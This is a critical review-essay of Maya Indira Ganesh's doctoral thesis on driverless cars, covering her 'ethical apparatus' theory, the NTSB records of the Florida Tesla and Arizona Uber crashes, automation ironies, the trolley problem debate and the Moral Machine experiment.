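# Maya Indira Ganesh's doctoral thesis on machine ethics and the driverless car

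## The thesis, its question and its sources

*The ethical apparatus* (2023) is a doctoral thesis on the driverless car by Maya Indira Ganesh, a researcher of technology and digital culture. Engineers, journalists and philosophers spent much of the 2010s calling this car "autonomous" and debating whether it could be "ethical". Ganesh asks how those two words came to be applied to a car, and what happens to the people around the car once they are. She does not propose a better ethics for cars or rank other people's proposals. The subtitle is "The material-discursive shaping of ethics, autonomy, and the driverless car". "Discourse" here means an organised way of speaking about a subject that determines what people can say and know about it. "Material-discursive" means that she studies the ways of speaking together with the instruments, tests and software that go with them.

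Ganesh wrote the thesis at Leuphana University Lüneburg for a doctorate in cultural sciences. She submitted it on 5 June 2021 and defended it on 17 March 2022, and the university published it on 22 November 2023. Martin Warnke was her supervisor and first reviewer. The other reviewers were Claus Pias and Nishant Shah, who had suggested the doctorate to her in 2015. Her academic setting was Leuphana's Centre for Digital Cultures, where media scholars work, and its MECS Institute for Advanced Study, which gave her a fellowship. This helps explain why the thesis treats the car much as a media scholar would treat television. Parts of the research had appeared earlier, including in "The ironies of autonomy", a 2020 article on crashes. ArtEZ Press later published her book *Auto-Correct*, which prompted the Institute of Network Cultures' interview *Irony is an opportunity for ambivalence* (2025).

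Ganesh spent close to 15 years in digital rights research and advocacy before entering academia, according to the Institute of Continuing Education at Cambridge, where she went on to teach. In *Maya Indira Ganesh on the Myth of Autonomy* (2021), an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, she said that hackers and activists had taught her to "look under the hood" of a technology and ask who designed it, and for whom. She takes the same approach to two adjectives in her thesis.

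### The terms and the question

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that make ethical decisions by following or learning human values. It involves choosing which values a machine ought to have and finding a way to write them into software. One proposal Ganesh mentions is an "ethics knob" for adjusting a car's moral settings.

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem, a thought experiment, in a 1967 essay on abortion. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. The driver can steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one, and the reader has to say whether that is permissible. In the version for driverless cars, the brakes fail and the software has to pick whom to hit.

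Machine learning software finds patterns in a large set of examples, turns them into a mathematical function and applies the function to new cases. For a car, many of the examples are street images that people have labelled by hand, and the new cases are whatever its cameras record on the road. The function represents a cyclist only as the pattern in the images that people labelled "cyclist".

Together, these raise the strange possibility that a car might learn from data whom to spare. The best-known attempt to gather such data is the Moral Machine, an online game from the MIT Media Lab in which the public answered versions of the trolley problem involving cars.

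Ganesh words her main question in two ways. On the opening page of the introduction it concerns knowledge: how the shaping of ethical decision-making and autonomous driving generates "computational knowledge about the world", and what that implies for human societies. Nearly forty pages later, where she sets out her questions formally, the "computational knowledge" has turned into "social and cultural transformations", and she asks what these imply for bodies, social relations and societies. Three sub-questions follow:

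1. Which social, cultural and material practices make up autonomous driving?
2. How does the discourse about the ethics of autonomous driving generate new kinds of "the ethical"?
3. What changes in social relations, spaces and bodies as autonomous driving emerges?

The later wording requires much more evidence. Documents and expert interviews are good evidence of how a profession talks and what it measures. To show that society has changed as a result, a researcher also needs evidence from the people affected, such as pedestrians or the workers who label images. Ganesh relies on other scholars for most of that evidence.

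The thesis focuses on two cases. The first is the debate about the ethics of driverless cars, which centres on the trolley problem. The second is a handful of fatal crashes, which looked nothing like those imagined in that debate.

### The evidence and its limits

Ganesh gathered her material between 2016 and 2020. She began by visiting BMW's factory in Leipzig and attending a workshop in Berlin at Here, a company that makes maps for driverless cars. She later went to a conference on AI and ethics in New Orleans and interviewed people in Michigan, Silicon Valley and Cambridge, Massachusetts. By her count, she did 20 in-depth, unstructured interviews with experts from universities, government and industry, two interviews with Tesla owners, and one test drive in a Tesla. The rest of her material came from desk research on official crash reports, industry standards such as the SAE levels (a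 scale from 0 to 5 for how much of the driving a vehicle does itself), company publicity, media coverage and the Moral Machine.

The interview count is less exact than it looks. An appendix lists 20 interviewees by name or role, but one is a doctor near Philadelphia, the friend with whom Ganesh took the test drive, and another is the philosopher Patrick Lin, who answered by email. That leaves 18 conversations with experts. The appendix lists the friend as a Tesla owner, although she was only thinking of buying one at the time of the drive, in March 2018, and bought it later against Ganesh's advice. Nobody else is listed as a Tesla owner, so it is unclear which entry is the second owner interview. Nine of the 20 entries have a note saying that Ganesh did not cite the person directly, or not by name. Those conversations may well have shaped her thinking, but readers cannot tell how.

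Ganesh found people through friends and social media, by writing to strangers, and by giving talks at events where others in the field would hear her. Many roboticists, scientists, software engineers and specialists in human-computer interaction never answered. Policy makers, lawyers, academics who study innovation and engineers inside car companies were readier to talk. Her shrewd explanation is that they too were trying to make sense of the software. In Germany especially, people were willing to talk to anyone who might have an answer to the "problem" of the car's ethics.

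This bias is less damaging in a study of how experts talk about the car than it would be elsewhere, because the people who interpret a technology for governments, courts and newspapers are the ones who spread its vocabulary. Ganesh singles out three experts as extremely influential in shaping the ethics debate, and she reached two of them, Lin and Jason Millar. The third, Iyad Rahwan, who led the group behind the Moral Machine, is missing from the list. The bias matters more where her argument depends on what the software does, because there she relies on published sources and on people who don't work closely with the code.

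Ganesh acknowledges other weaknesses. She used no interview guide, so the conversations covered different things, and she warns against treating them as equivalent. Some were "unexpected and fleeting", and the test drive was unplanned. She also could not easily read German documents or hold interviews in German, which matters because she was working in Germany, a country with a large car industry and one of the first government reports on the ethics of automated driving. The thesis therefore focuses more on North America, where companies were testing the cars in public. These limits are not unusual in qualitative research, but they mean the interviews can show only that an idea was circulating among experts, not how common it was.

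The disclosure at the front of the thesis lists about a dozen bodies that supported the research directly or indirectly, including the Rockefeller Foundation, the Berggruen Institute, several universities and the carmaker Daimler. The support ranged from short consultancy contracts and travel costs to research fellowships, and Ganesh does not break it down by funder. Daimler was also a source for the research. She thanks two members of its futures research group for including her in their work on autonomous driving, and her schedule lists a research salon with the company in Berlin in November 2018. She criticizes the industry in her chapters, so it is difficult to see what Daimler gained from the arrangement. It would still help to know what the company paid for, since it also gave her access.

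### The ethical apparatus

Ganesh combines two meanings of "apparatus" in the title. The word can mean a measuring instrument, and it is also the usual English translation of *dispositif*, the French philosopher Michel Foucault's word for a network through which power and knowledge operate.

Ganesh takes the idea of the instrument from Karen Barad, a theorist of science at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Barad builds a philosophy on a thought experiment by the physicist Niels Bohr, in which electrons behave as waves or as particles depending on how the experimenter sets up the equipment. Werner Heisenberg had concluded from quantum physics that measuring one quantity disturbs another, which limits what anyone can know. On Barad's reading, Bohr drew a conclusion about reality itself, that the property being measured belongs to the whole arrangement, including the instrument, and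 is not settled in the electron beforehand.

Ganesh illustrates this with a scale that stops at 100. A value of 101 may exist, but the device cannot register it, and nobody who relies on the device will report it. Anyone who wonders why the scale ends at 100 has to ask where the device came from and what its makers cared about. It is not obvious where to stop asking. Barad follows a laboratory experiment outwards, from the computer that collects the data to the printer and the person who loaded the paper, and asks where the apparatus ends.

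The example of the scale supports a much weaker claim than that of the electron. Ganesh herself says that 101 still exists when a scale stops at 100. In Bohr's account, by contrast, the experimental arrangement determines what there is to be measured. The weaker claim is enough for an argument about cars, and accepting it doesn't require a position on quantum physics. A measure determines what goes on the record, and once engineers, officials or insurers act on that record, its omissions have consequences well beyond the instrument.

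Ganesh uses predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur, to show how this happens in machine learning. The software learns from past crime records, which reflect where the police were looking as well as where crimes took place. A heavily patrolled district has a long record, so the model marks it as a likely site of future crime. That forecast can then guide what the police do next, so a model meant to describe the district ends up changing it. Computer vision, the software that classifies what a car's cameras and other sensors record, also depends on the examples it learns from. Ganesh cites a 2019 study by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, which found that object-detection systems of the kind used in driverless cars were worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. She attributes such failures to training images in which lighter skin is the norm.

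But an instrument has little authority until people adopt it, cite it and write it into rules. Foucault's concept of the apparatus helps explain this process. An apparatus is a "thoroughly heterogenous ensemble" of institutions, laws, administrative measures, scientific statements, moral propositions and other elements, and Foucault is interested in the relations among them. A way of speaking may serve as an institution's official programme at one moment and justify or hide what the institution does at another. Foucault adds that an apparatus forms at a particular time in history in response to an urgent need.

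For the driverless car, the need is safety. Carmakers and officials present the car as the answer to deaths caused by bad human driving, but the public then needs reassurance about a car without a driver. A standards committee publishes a scale of automation. California makes companies report how often a human had to take over from the software. Philosophers adapt a thought experiment, newspapers print it, and Germany's transport ministry publishes a report on ethics. Nobody coordinates these activities, but Ganesh argues that together they make it seem natural to speak of autonomy and ethics as things a car could have inside it, like an engine. She uses the term "ethical apparatus" for this assembly of measuring devices, institutions and ways of speaking.

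Barad and Foucault both tend to leave out individual speakers, which would be a problem for a thesis that includes 20 interviews. Ganesh therefore borrows from a German school of sociology that applies Foucault's idea of discourse to people, and to the books, articles and broadcasts in which they compete to define a subject. She uses this approach to justify treating a philosopher's email as evidence. She also draws on Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber, who had studied "autonomous" weapons and concluded that autonomy arises in particular arrangements of people and machines, and that treating it as a property of the machine hides the people.

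Ganesh distinguishes between the ethics of a technology and an ethical technology, and the "ethical" in her term "ethical apparatus" does not mean that the apparatus behaves well. The ethics of a technology includes everything around its design, such as who was in the room, what they discussed and who paid for the time. She cites Katie Shilton's study of a design laboratory that was building an app with implications for privacy, where values entered the design because the team had the time and money for meetings about them. An ethical technology has its ethics in its output, as a decision that the machine computes. Ganesh's complaint is that researchers in machine ethics overlook the ethics of a technology when they pursue an ethical technology.

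The concept of an apparatus is so broad that it is hard to imagine a finding that would show it to be wrong. Almost anything can belong to an apparatus, and Ganesh says she chose her sites because she believed them relevant. She also says that the apparatus is not a visible machine whose parts one could map. A reader can still test the individual links, such as whether a given scale shaped what lawmakers and journalists wrote, or whether a thought experiment ever reached the engineers.

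### A robot, a data infrastructure and a car

Ganesh gives three answers to the question of what a driverless car is, and holds that all of them are true at once. She calls this "multivalent ontologies", loosely after valency in chemistry, the capacity of an atom to combine with others. Ganesh's *New book announcement. Auto-correct* suggests that all three answers reappear in her later book.

People imagine the driverless car first of all as a robot, with an artificial mind that takes the driver's place. Ganesh finds this picture in films such as *Minority Report* and in what executives say. In December 2020 John Krafcik, then head of the driverless-car company Waymo, described the human driver on Twitter as a mix of hardware and software, and said his company was building a replacement. The software firm Drive.ai said it was "building the brain of driverless cars". Talk of ethical cars depends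 on this picture, since only something with a mind of its own could face a moral dilemma.

The thesis treats the driverless car as a data infrastructure. The car's "brain" is spread across sensors, cloud servers, detailed maps, and lidar, which measures distances with pulses of light. These parts have many owners and sit in many places. Ganesh cites a 2017 survey by the investment firm Comet Labs that counted 263 companies working on driverless-car technology, many of them small and obscure. The infrastructure also includes the people who label the images from which the software learns.

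The driverless car is still an automobile, with a century of roads, traffic law, insurance and advertising behind it. Manufacturers have been automating cars gradually for about forty years, and they began to rely on computers for safety long before anyone proposed an ethical car. They introduced computer simulation into crash testing from the 1970s, and after a decade-long campaign the industry came to believe that testing with mathematics was cheaper than testing on the road or in the laboratory. Engineers call this change "road-to-lab-to-math". Ganesh can therefore present the computing of ethics as a late step in the car industry's long shift toward computation, which makes it seem much less like science fiction.

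The three answers help explain why experts disagreed so badly about when the driverless car would arrive. As a robot, it was still in the future when Ganesh finished writing in 2021. As an infrastructure, it was under construction, and Germany was fitting out stretches of motorway as digital test beds. As a car, it had been on the road all along. The answers also differ on who or what is to blame for a crash. If the driverless car is a robot, a fatal crash is the result of a bad decision, and the remedy is a better way of deciding, which machine ethics is meant to provide. If it is an infrastructure, the fault may be a wrongly labelled image or an out-of-date map, the work of people who were nowhere near the road. If it is an ordinary car, it has a driver, and there are long-established laws for holding drivers responsible.

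## What standards, crash records and interviews show about the car's autonomy

Whether a driverless car has a driver depends partly on definitions. The car industry's official scale, from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers), sorts cars into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. A Level 4 car drives itself without supervision in certain places or conditions, and a Level 5 car does so in any conditions a human driver could manage. SAE published a first version in January 2014 and a fuller one in September 2016. That same month, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, built the scale into its policy on automated vehicles. This history comes from *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a crash report by the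 National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

Ganesh calls the scale a rule of thumb that "has taken on the status of fact". She pays particular attention to SAE's chart, which journalists and lawmakers copied widely. It showed a solid grey figure at a steering wheel, and both faded to dotted outlines as the levels rose. SAE left the figure out of its 2018 update. Ganesh objects that the chart makes automation look like steady progress towards a car with nobody in it, and ignores the automation in ordinary cars, such as parking and lane-keeping assistance. She also borrows Liza Dixon's word "autonowashing" for the gap between how sellers describe a system and what it can do.

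These are fair complaints, but the scale is useful, and Ganesh's chapter would have benefited from it. The levels describe who has to watch the road, not how well the car drives, so a bad Level 4 car could easily be more dangerous than a good Level 2 one. Ganesh describes the cars in the two main crashes she discusses as running on "auto-pilot", but one was a Level 2 car that a customer had bought, and the other was an Uber prototype meant to drive itself along a fixed route, with an employee on board in case it failed.

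Ganesh's other measure is California's yearly count of takeovers, or "disengagements", which includes cases where the software hands back control. A company can improve its figures by testing on empty highways instead of in a crowded city. Ganesh calls every disengagement "a mini-crash in itself" and credits Nishant Shah with the idea.

A bare count of disengagements would treat very different events as equal. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on the Arizona crash, describes two from one trip. About 19 minutes before the collision, the software warned that it was disengaging. The operator took control three seconds later, made a note on a tablet and switched the system back on. She disengaged it again by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit a pedestrian. Uber's tablet did give operators a choice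 of icons after they took over, with "Critical" for a potential hazard and "Autonomy" for odd but harmless behaviour.

### The question of where

Both measures treat autonomy as an exchange between a person and a machine. Two of Ganesh's interviewees talked about the road instead. Brandon Schoettle, who studies human factors in engineering, told her that driverless cars tended to stop entirely when they met something unfamiliar. In an experiment he ran with snow covering the lane markings, human drivers still kept roughly to their lanes, but the automated cars could not find theirs without the markings.

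When Ganesh asked Sven Beiker, an automotive engineer in California who advises software companies, when the driverless car would be ready, he said the question was where it would be ready. An airport bus on a fixed path where nothing unusual happens could do without a driver long before a car in ordinary traffic could. Ganesh notes that the technology commentator Benedict Evans had already made this point in print, and that Beiker may have been repeating it. It is probably still the most useful remark in her interviews.

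The consulting firm KPMG's Autonomous Vehicles Readiness Index scores countries on their laws, infrastructure, technology and public acceptance. The Netherlands scored highest, at 27.73, and India lowest, at 6.14. It is hard to take this precision seriously, because KPMG combines countable things, such as charging stations, with a score for "change readiness" built from other KPMG indices.

### The Florida crash

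Ganesh lists four fatal crashes, in Hebei, Florida, Arizona and California, and concentrates on Florida and Arizona because so much official evidence about them is public. She finds that all four involved a "faulty handover" from the software to a driver who was distracted or slow. The NTSB's evidence suggests there was hardly any handover.

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was travelling on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, in a Tesla Model S, with Tesla's Autopilot controlling the speed and steering. A truck coming the other way turned left across his path, and the car went under its trailer at 74 mph, which tore off the roof and killed him. Ganesh calls Brown a test driver and writes that the car mistook the white side of the truck for the early morning sky. But he had bought the car new the year before, and the crash happened at 4:36 in the afternoon, in clear weather, with the sun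 high behind him. She may have been thinking of a later crash between a Tesla and a truck in Florida, which happened at 6:17 a.m. according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

Ganesh makes a more important mistake about the warnings. She writes that Brown did not respond to alerts to take over and had only three seconds to act, but the car gave him no alert about the truck. The NTSB found no record that the software had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object, so the car did not slow down or apply its emergency brakes. Brown and the truck driver could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, but Brown never braked or steered. His last action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the impact.

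The alerts he did get were about his hands, because Autopilot judged the driver's attention by measuring the force on the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time it detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. A message telling him to hold the wheel appeared seven times, followed six times by a chime, but he could restart the sequence by touching the wheel. Tesla's manual told owners to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps. This highway had side roads and private driveways, but the software would have let him drive at 90 mph on it.

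The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long. NHTSA found no defect, noting that carmakers had not designed the emergency brakes of the time to deal reliably with vehicles crossing in front. Tesla nevertheless changed its software that September so that a driver who triggered three rounds of warnings lost automatic steering for an hour or until the car restarted.

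### The Arizona crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Vasquez |
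|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
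| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car was doing 39 mph when it hit Herzberg, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The sensors picked up Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had also built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the car relied on Vasquez but did not alert her. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but it switched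 off whenever Uber's system was on. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

Ganesh writes that computer vision failed and the car handed control back to a driver who took too long. The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to do much. But she also claims that it is close to impossible for a human to step in before the last moment, and the NTSB's evidence goes against this. When police took the same car back to the road at night, an officer could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Although Vasquez could not have corrected the software's classification, she could have seen a woman in the road and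 braked. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

Ganesh also makes a serious error when she writes that Vasquez "was found guilty" of negligent homicide. Prosecutors had charged Vasquez with that offence in 2020, but no court had convicted her when Ganesh submitted the thesis. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

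### A test drive near Philadelphia

Ganesh's test drive took place in the same month as the Arizona crash. Her friend, Tuhina Raman, hoped that a Tesla would free up time on her long commute. Raman found the ride so smooth that it was easy to forget she was driving, but she could not keep Autopilot on. The Tesla representative told her to rest her hands on the wheel and let it guide her. If she held it too tightly, the system registered her grip as an attempt to steer and switched itself off with a beep. She was alarmed when the car overtook another more closely than she liked, and for the rest of the drive she tightened her grip whenever its driving confused her. The representative kept urging her to let Autopilot do its job. Raman said, "It's like you have to learn to drive all over again!"

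In Florida, Brown once went nearly six minutes without Autopilot detecting his hands, and the car kept driving. Raman, who was watching closely, kept losing Autopilot because she reacted to what she saw. Force on a steering wheel is a poor measure of attention, and Ganesh's idea of an ethical apparatus should help people notice instruments like this.

A first outing with a salesman in the car can show that the system confuses a beginner, but not how people drive once they are used to it. Ganesh does not follow Raman through her first months as an owner. Brown's trip suggests that experienced drivers may instead trust the car too much.

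### From the irony of automation to the irony of autonomy

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, in work on the "ironies of automation". Designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator loses skill through lack of practice but still has to take over at short notice when something goes wrong. Ganesh traces the problem to aviation, where engineers had been dividing work between people and machines since the 1950s. Routine tasks with fixed steps are the easiest to automate, while tasks that take judgment, such as landing a plane in bad weather, tend to stay with the pilot.

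The Arizona crash closely fits Bainbridge's account. Vasquez had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had travelled it about 50,000 times. The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency" and faults Uber for doing too little about it. A few months before the crash, the company had stopped sending a second employee in each car, which let it put more cars on the road. It had a camera pointing at the operator but seldom checked the video.

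Ganesh first published her extension of Bainbridge's argument in 2020, in the article "The ironies of autonomy". Her irony extends beyond the person in the driver's seat, because a car that is supposed to replace humans also needs workers whom its passengers never see. When the car fails, a human takes the blame.

Ganesh describes the workers' role using Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi's term "heteromation", which means poorly paid or unpaid human work that keeps an automated system running. Ekbia and Nardi write that the machine takes centre stage in automation, while in heteromation "the machine calls for help". Ganesh's main example is the labelling of street images. She cites research showing that the European industry buys this work from specialist online platforms, many of which market themselves as AI companies, and that firms hire people in low-income countries to do it. Internet users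 also do some of the labelling for free when they click on pictures of storefronts to get through a security check. Drivers contribute data too. The start-up Comma AI, which had collected more than 20 million miles of data, sold a $700 dashboard camera that recorded its customers' driving.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, imagined using crowd workers during the drive itself. If a car could not interpret something, he told Ganesh, a company with a 5G connection could "just patch in crowd workers from Pakistan or wherever". Ganesh points out that he assumed a flawless connection between the car and Pakistan.

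This is good evidence that the work exists and that companies pay little for it. The evidence linking it to the crashes is much weaker. Ganesh suggests that a wrongly labelled image might cause a crash, and she cites a finding of substantial errors in ready-made training data. But the NTSB did not include a bad label among the causes it gave for either the Florida or the Arizona crash. In Arizona, much of the trouble came from rules that Uber's engineers had written for tracking objects and braking.

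Ganesh discusses blame using the work of the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone. A crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, and in a "moral crumple zone" a person absorbs the responsibility for a system over which they had limited control. Vasquez is a strong but imperfect example. Prosecutors charged only her, although the NTSB listed Uber's weak safety culture, Arizona's thin oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. But Vasquez was breaking a company rule against using a phone, and she had more control over the outcome than Elish's metaphor implies. The Florida crash fits less well because, although Brown's inattention was part of the official cause, police cited the truck driver, who had nothing to do with the automation.

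Ganesh expects companies to respond by watching drivers more closely and using the recordings to protect themselves from liability. The Arizona case partly supports her prediction. Uber's camera did little to keep Vasquez attentive before the crash, but its footage later showed in detail where she had been looking. The NTSB nonetheless welcomed Uber's later decision to monitor operators in real time, because an alert operator might save someone's life. The same camera can improve safety and protect a company from liability, and the company's reasons for installing it don't determine which it ends up doing.

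### Driverless taxis and the limits of two crashes

Ganesh writes that autonomy in the sense of self-driving "does not exist" and is a "popular imaginary". Her claim holds for Level 5, but it was already doubtful for lower levels when she submitted the thesis in June 2021. Waymo had opened a taxi service with no one at the wheel to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, and it now runs such taxis in several American cities.

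Beiker's answer has held up better. The taxis work in areas that the company has chosen and mapped, so their autonomy still depends on where they are. Ganesh makes the same argument when she treats the car as an infrastructure. But mapping doesn't guarantee safety, since Uber had mapped the Tempe route in detail and its car still failed to handle a woman walking across the road.

The taxis also limit where the irony of autonomy applies. Nobody sits in the driver's seat to get bored, lose their skills or take the blame, and the company is the obvious party to answer for a crash. Bainbridge's problem therefore applies to cars that drive themselves under human supervision, but may not apply to every driverless car. Supervised systems are still common in the cars people buy. The NTSB's *Automated Vehicles* warns that driver assistance systems have considerable limitations and that their designers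 assume the driver is always engaged. Heteromation continues even without a driver, since Waymo employs remote staff whom the software can contact for guidance. Ganesh's argument raises the question of whether one of them could end up in Vasquez's position, but her cases don't provide an answer.

The crashes also can't show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Ganesh begins her chapter with a claim from NHTSA's website that human error causes 94% of crashes, and contrasts it with four deaths. A comparison would need the number of miles that people and software had each driven on similar roads, and she gives neither figure. Her two main cases have unusually full public records, and the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* refers to many more investigations since the Florida crash. Detailed reports on two crashes are very good evidence of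 how particular systems failed, but they become outdated quickly. By September 2018 Uber had changed its software so much that, in the company's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the car began braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact.

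## The trolley problem and the Moral Machine as attempts to compute ethics

Ganesh's fifth chapter is about a debate over a car whose software recognises everybody on the road and only has to choose whom to hit. The software did not choose between victims in either of the two crashes she examines most closely in the thesis.

### Three ways to program ethics

Ganesh divides machine ethics into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. In a top-down approach, designers write the rules first and program the machine to follow them. One example is a mandatory ethics setting that is the same in every car. If owners could choose their own settings, most might choose to save themselves. But Ganesh thinks it would be nearly impossible to agree on one setting, and that fixed rules work badly in situations their designers did not foresee.

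In a bottom-up approach, software derives its rules from patterns in what people do or say. One of Ganesh's examples is the "ethics bot" proposed by Amitai and Oren Etzioni. It would watch how a person sets their thermostat at home, infer how much they care about saving energy, and eventually apply such preferences to how their car drives. She objects to the surveillance and doubts that a method for heating one house would work for a city's traffic. Software that learns from people can also pick up their worst habits, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when it learned abuse from internet users. Her deeper objection is that learning from examples works best when the designers know what the goal is, and in a moral dilemma people disagree about the goal.

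Hybrid approaches combine the two. Bhargava and Kim proposed giving numerical scores to possible crashes, such as hitting a child, an animal or a cyclist in a helmet, and adjusting them for how well each vehicle would withstand the impact. Manufacturers could crowdsource the scores and offer customers a "moral navigation system". Ganesh points out that the driver would still make the final decision.

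Ganesh also counts a scheme by the company Mobileye as a hybrid. Mobileye worked backwards from 37 common types of crash to rules that might prevent them, such as keeping a safe distance. She finds the detail startling but asks what happens in crashes outside the 37. The question is fair, but rules that prevented the common crashes would be well worth having. They also don't require anyone to rank lives, so they look more like traffic rules than an attempt to compute ethics.

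### How the trolley problem moved to cars

Two philosophers did much to bring the trolley problem into this field. Jason Millar, a former engineer at the University of Ottawa, imagined a man called Steve in a self-driving car on a narrow mountain road. A child trips and falls at the entrance to a tunnel. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. Millar asks who should make this choice. He worries that designers decide for users without asking them, and he wants designers to think carefully about how much to delegate to a machine.

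Patrick Lin, of California Polytechnic State University, imagines a driverless car behind a truck that is about to shed its load. The car can swerve towards a motorcyclist with a helmet or one without. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises deaths would swerve towards the more responsible person. Lin's case shows that a rule that seems sensible can put people at greater risk for being careful.

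Both men told Ganesh they meant these stories to provoke discussion. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher then working at a Silicon Valley company, said the trolley problem was a way to get computer scientists thinking about values in software design. He added that big technology companies like to learn things and "to be seen to be learning stuff". Two other ethicists, Pak-Hang Wong and Cansu Canca, were bemused by the dilemma's popularity.

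In his email to Ganesh, Lin wrote that it was "technically true" that he was the first to connect the trolley problem explicitly to self-driving cars, though he thought someone else would eventually have done it. He defended the dilemma by comparing it to a scientific experiment, which also sets up artificial conditions. Ganesh replies that science is a collective, accountable activity, whereas a thought experiment is private reflection. Her reply misses some of Lin's point, because changing one detail at a time, such as the helmet, is a good way to find out which details affect people's judgement. Lin did not say that this method tells an engineer what to build, and it does not.

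Journalists liked the dilemma even more than the philosophers did. Millar recalled that he, Lin and Noah Goodall received so many interview requests that they had to share them out. He blamed the media for reducing the ethics of driverless cars to the trolley problem, but admitted that he and Lin had been extremely visible in the coverage. The dilemma appeared in TED talks, the television series *The Good Place* and many internet memes, and one headline called it the thorniest dilemma in technology. Some coverage was more careful. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, a 2018 article on the Moral Machine, calls the dilemma "thankfully rare" in its starkest form.

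Ganesh has good evidence that the trolley problem became famous and that its promoters had modest aims for it. She does not measure how much of the coverage of driverless cars was about it, and says a fuller study of the media would be valuable. She also accepts that nobody has made it the basis of a real car's ethics.

### What the Moral Machine asked, and what people answered

The Moral Machine is Ganesh's main example of the bottom-up approach. Its designers put it online in June 2016. Each session had 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car with failed brakes was about to kill one of two groups, and players clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

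Each group had between one and five members, drawn from 20 characters including a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal and a cat. One dilemma per session was completely random. The other 12 tested gender, age, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of lives, with two dilemmas for each. In every dilemma, the software also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside it, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Ganesh lists only seven of these nine factors. She leaves out swerving and the number of lives, the two that the original trolley problem is about.

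The researchers used conjoint analysis, a method for surveys in which people choose between bundles of features, to work out how much each factor mattered. For age, they compared how often players spared the young and the old. The software shuffled the other features at random, so their effects should roughly cancel out over millions of choices, and any remaining gap should be due to age. The gap was 0.49, which means that players spared the young about three times in four when choosing between a young group and an old one.

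Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare women, fit people, people of higher status and pedestrians crossing legally. When the researchers compared single characters, a baby in a stroller ranked highest, and a criminal ranked below a dog.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. In the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, the preference for the young was much weaker. The Southern cluster, mainly Latin American countries and places with French influence, had a stronger preference for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally, and players from more unequal countries had a stronger preference for high-status characters. Ganesh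 describes some of these results as reversals, saying that some places valued the old over the young, but the paper describes them as differences of degree.

The more a country differed from the United States on an established survey of cultural values, the more its players' answers tended to differ from American ones. This correlation of 0.49 indicates that the results are not just noise. But the players chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

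### Turning the answers into a decision

The researchers had built the website to study how people judge such cases. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, realised that software could use the same answers to make decisions. This team included members of the Moral Machine group, and it had 18.25 million answers from 1.3 million players. Its system has four steps:

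1. People compare pairs of outcomes, as they do in the game.
2. For each person, the software estimates a weight for each of 23 features, such as the number of girls in a group or whether pedestrians are crossing illegally. An outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights.
3. The software averages everybody's weights.
4. On the road, the car scores the outcomes open to it with the average weights and takes the one with the highest score.

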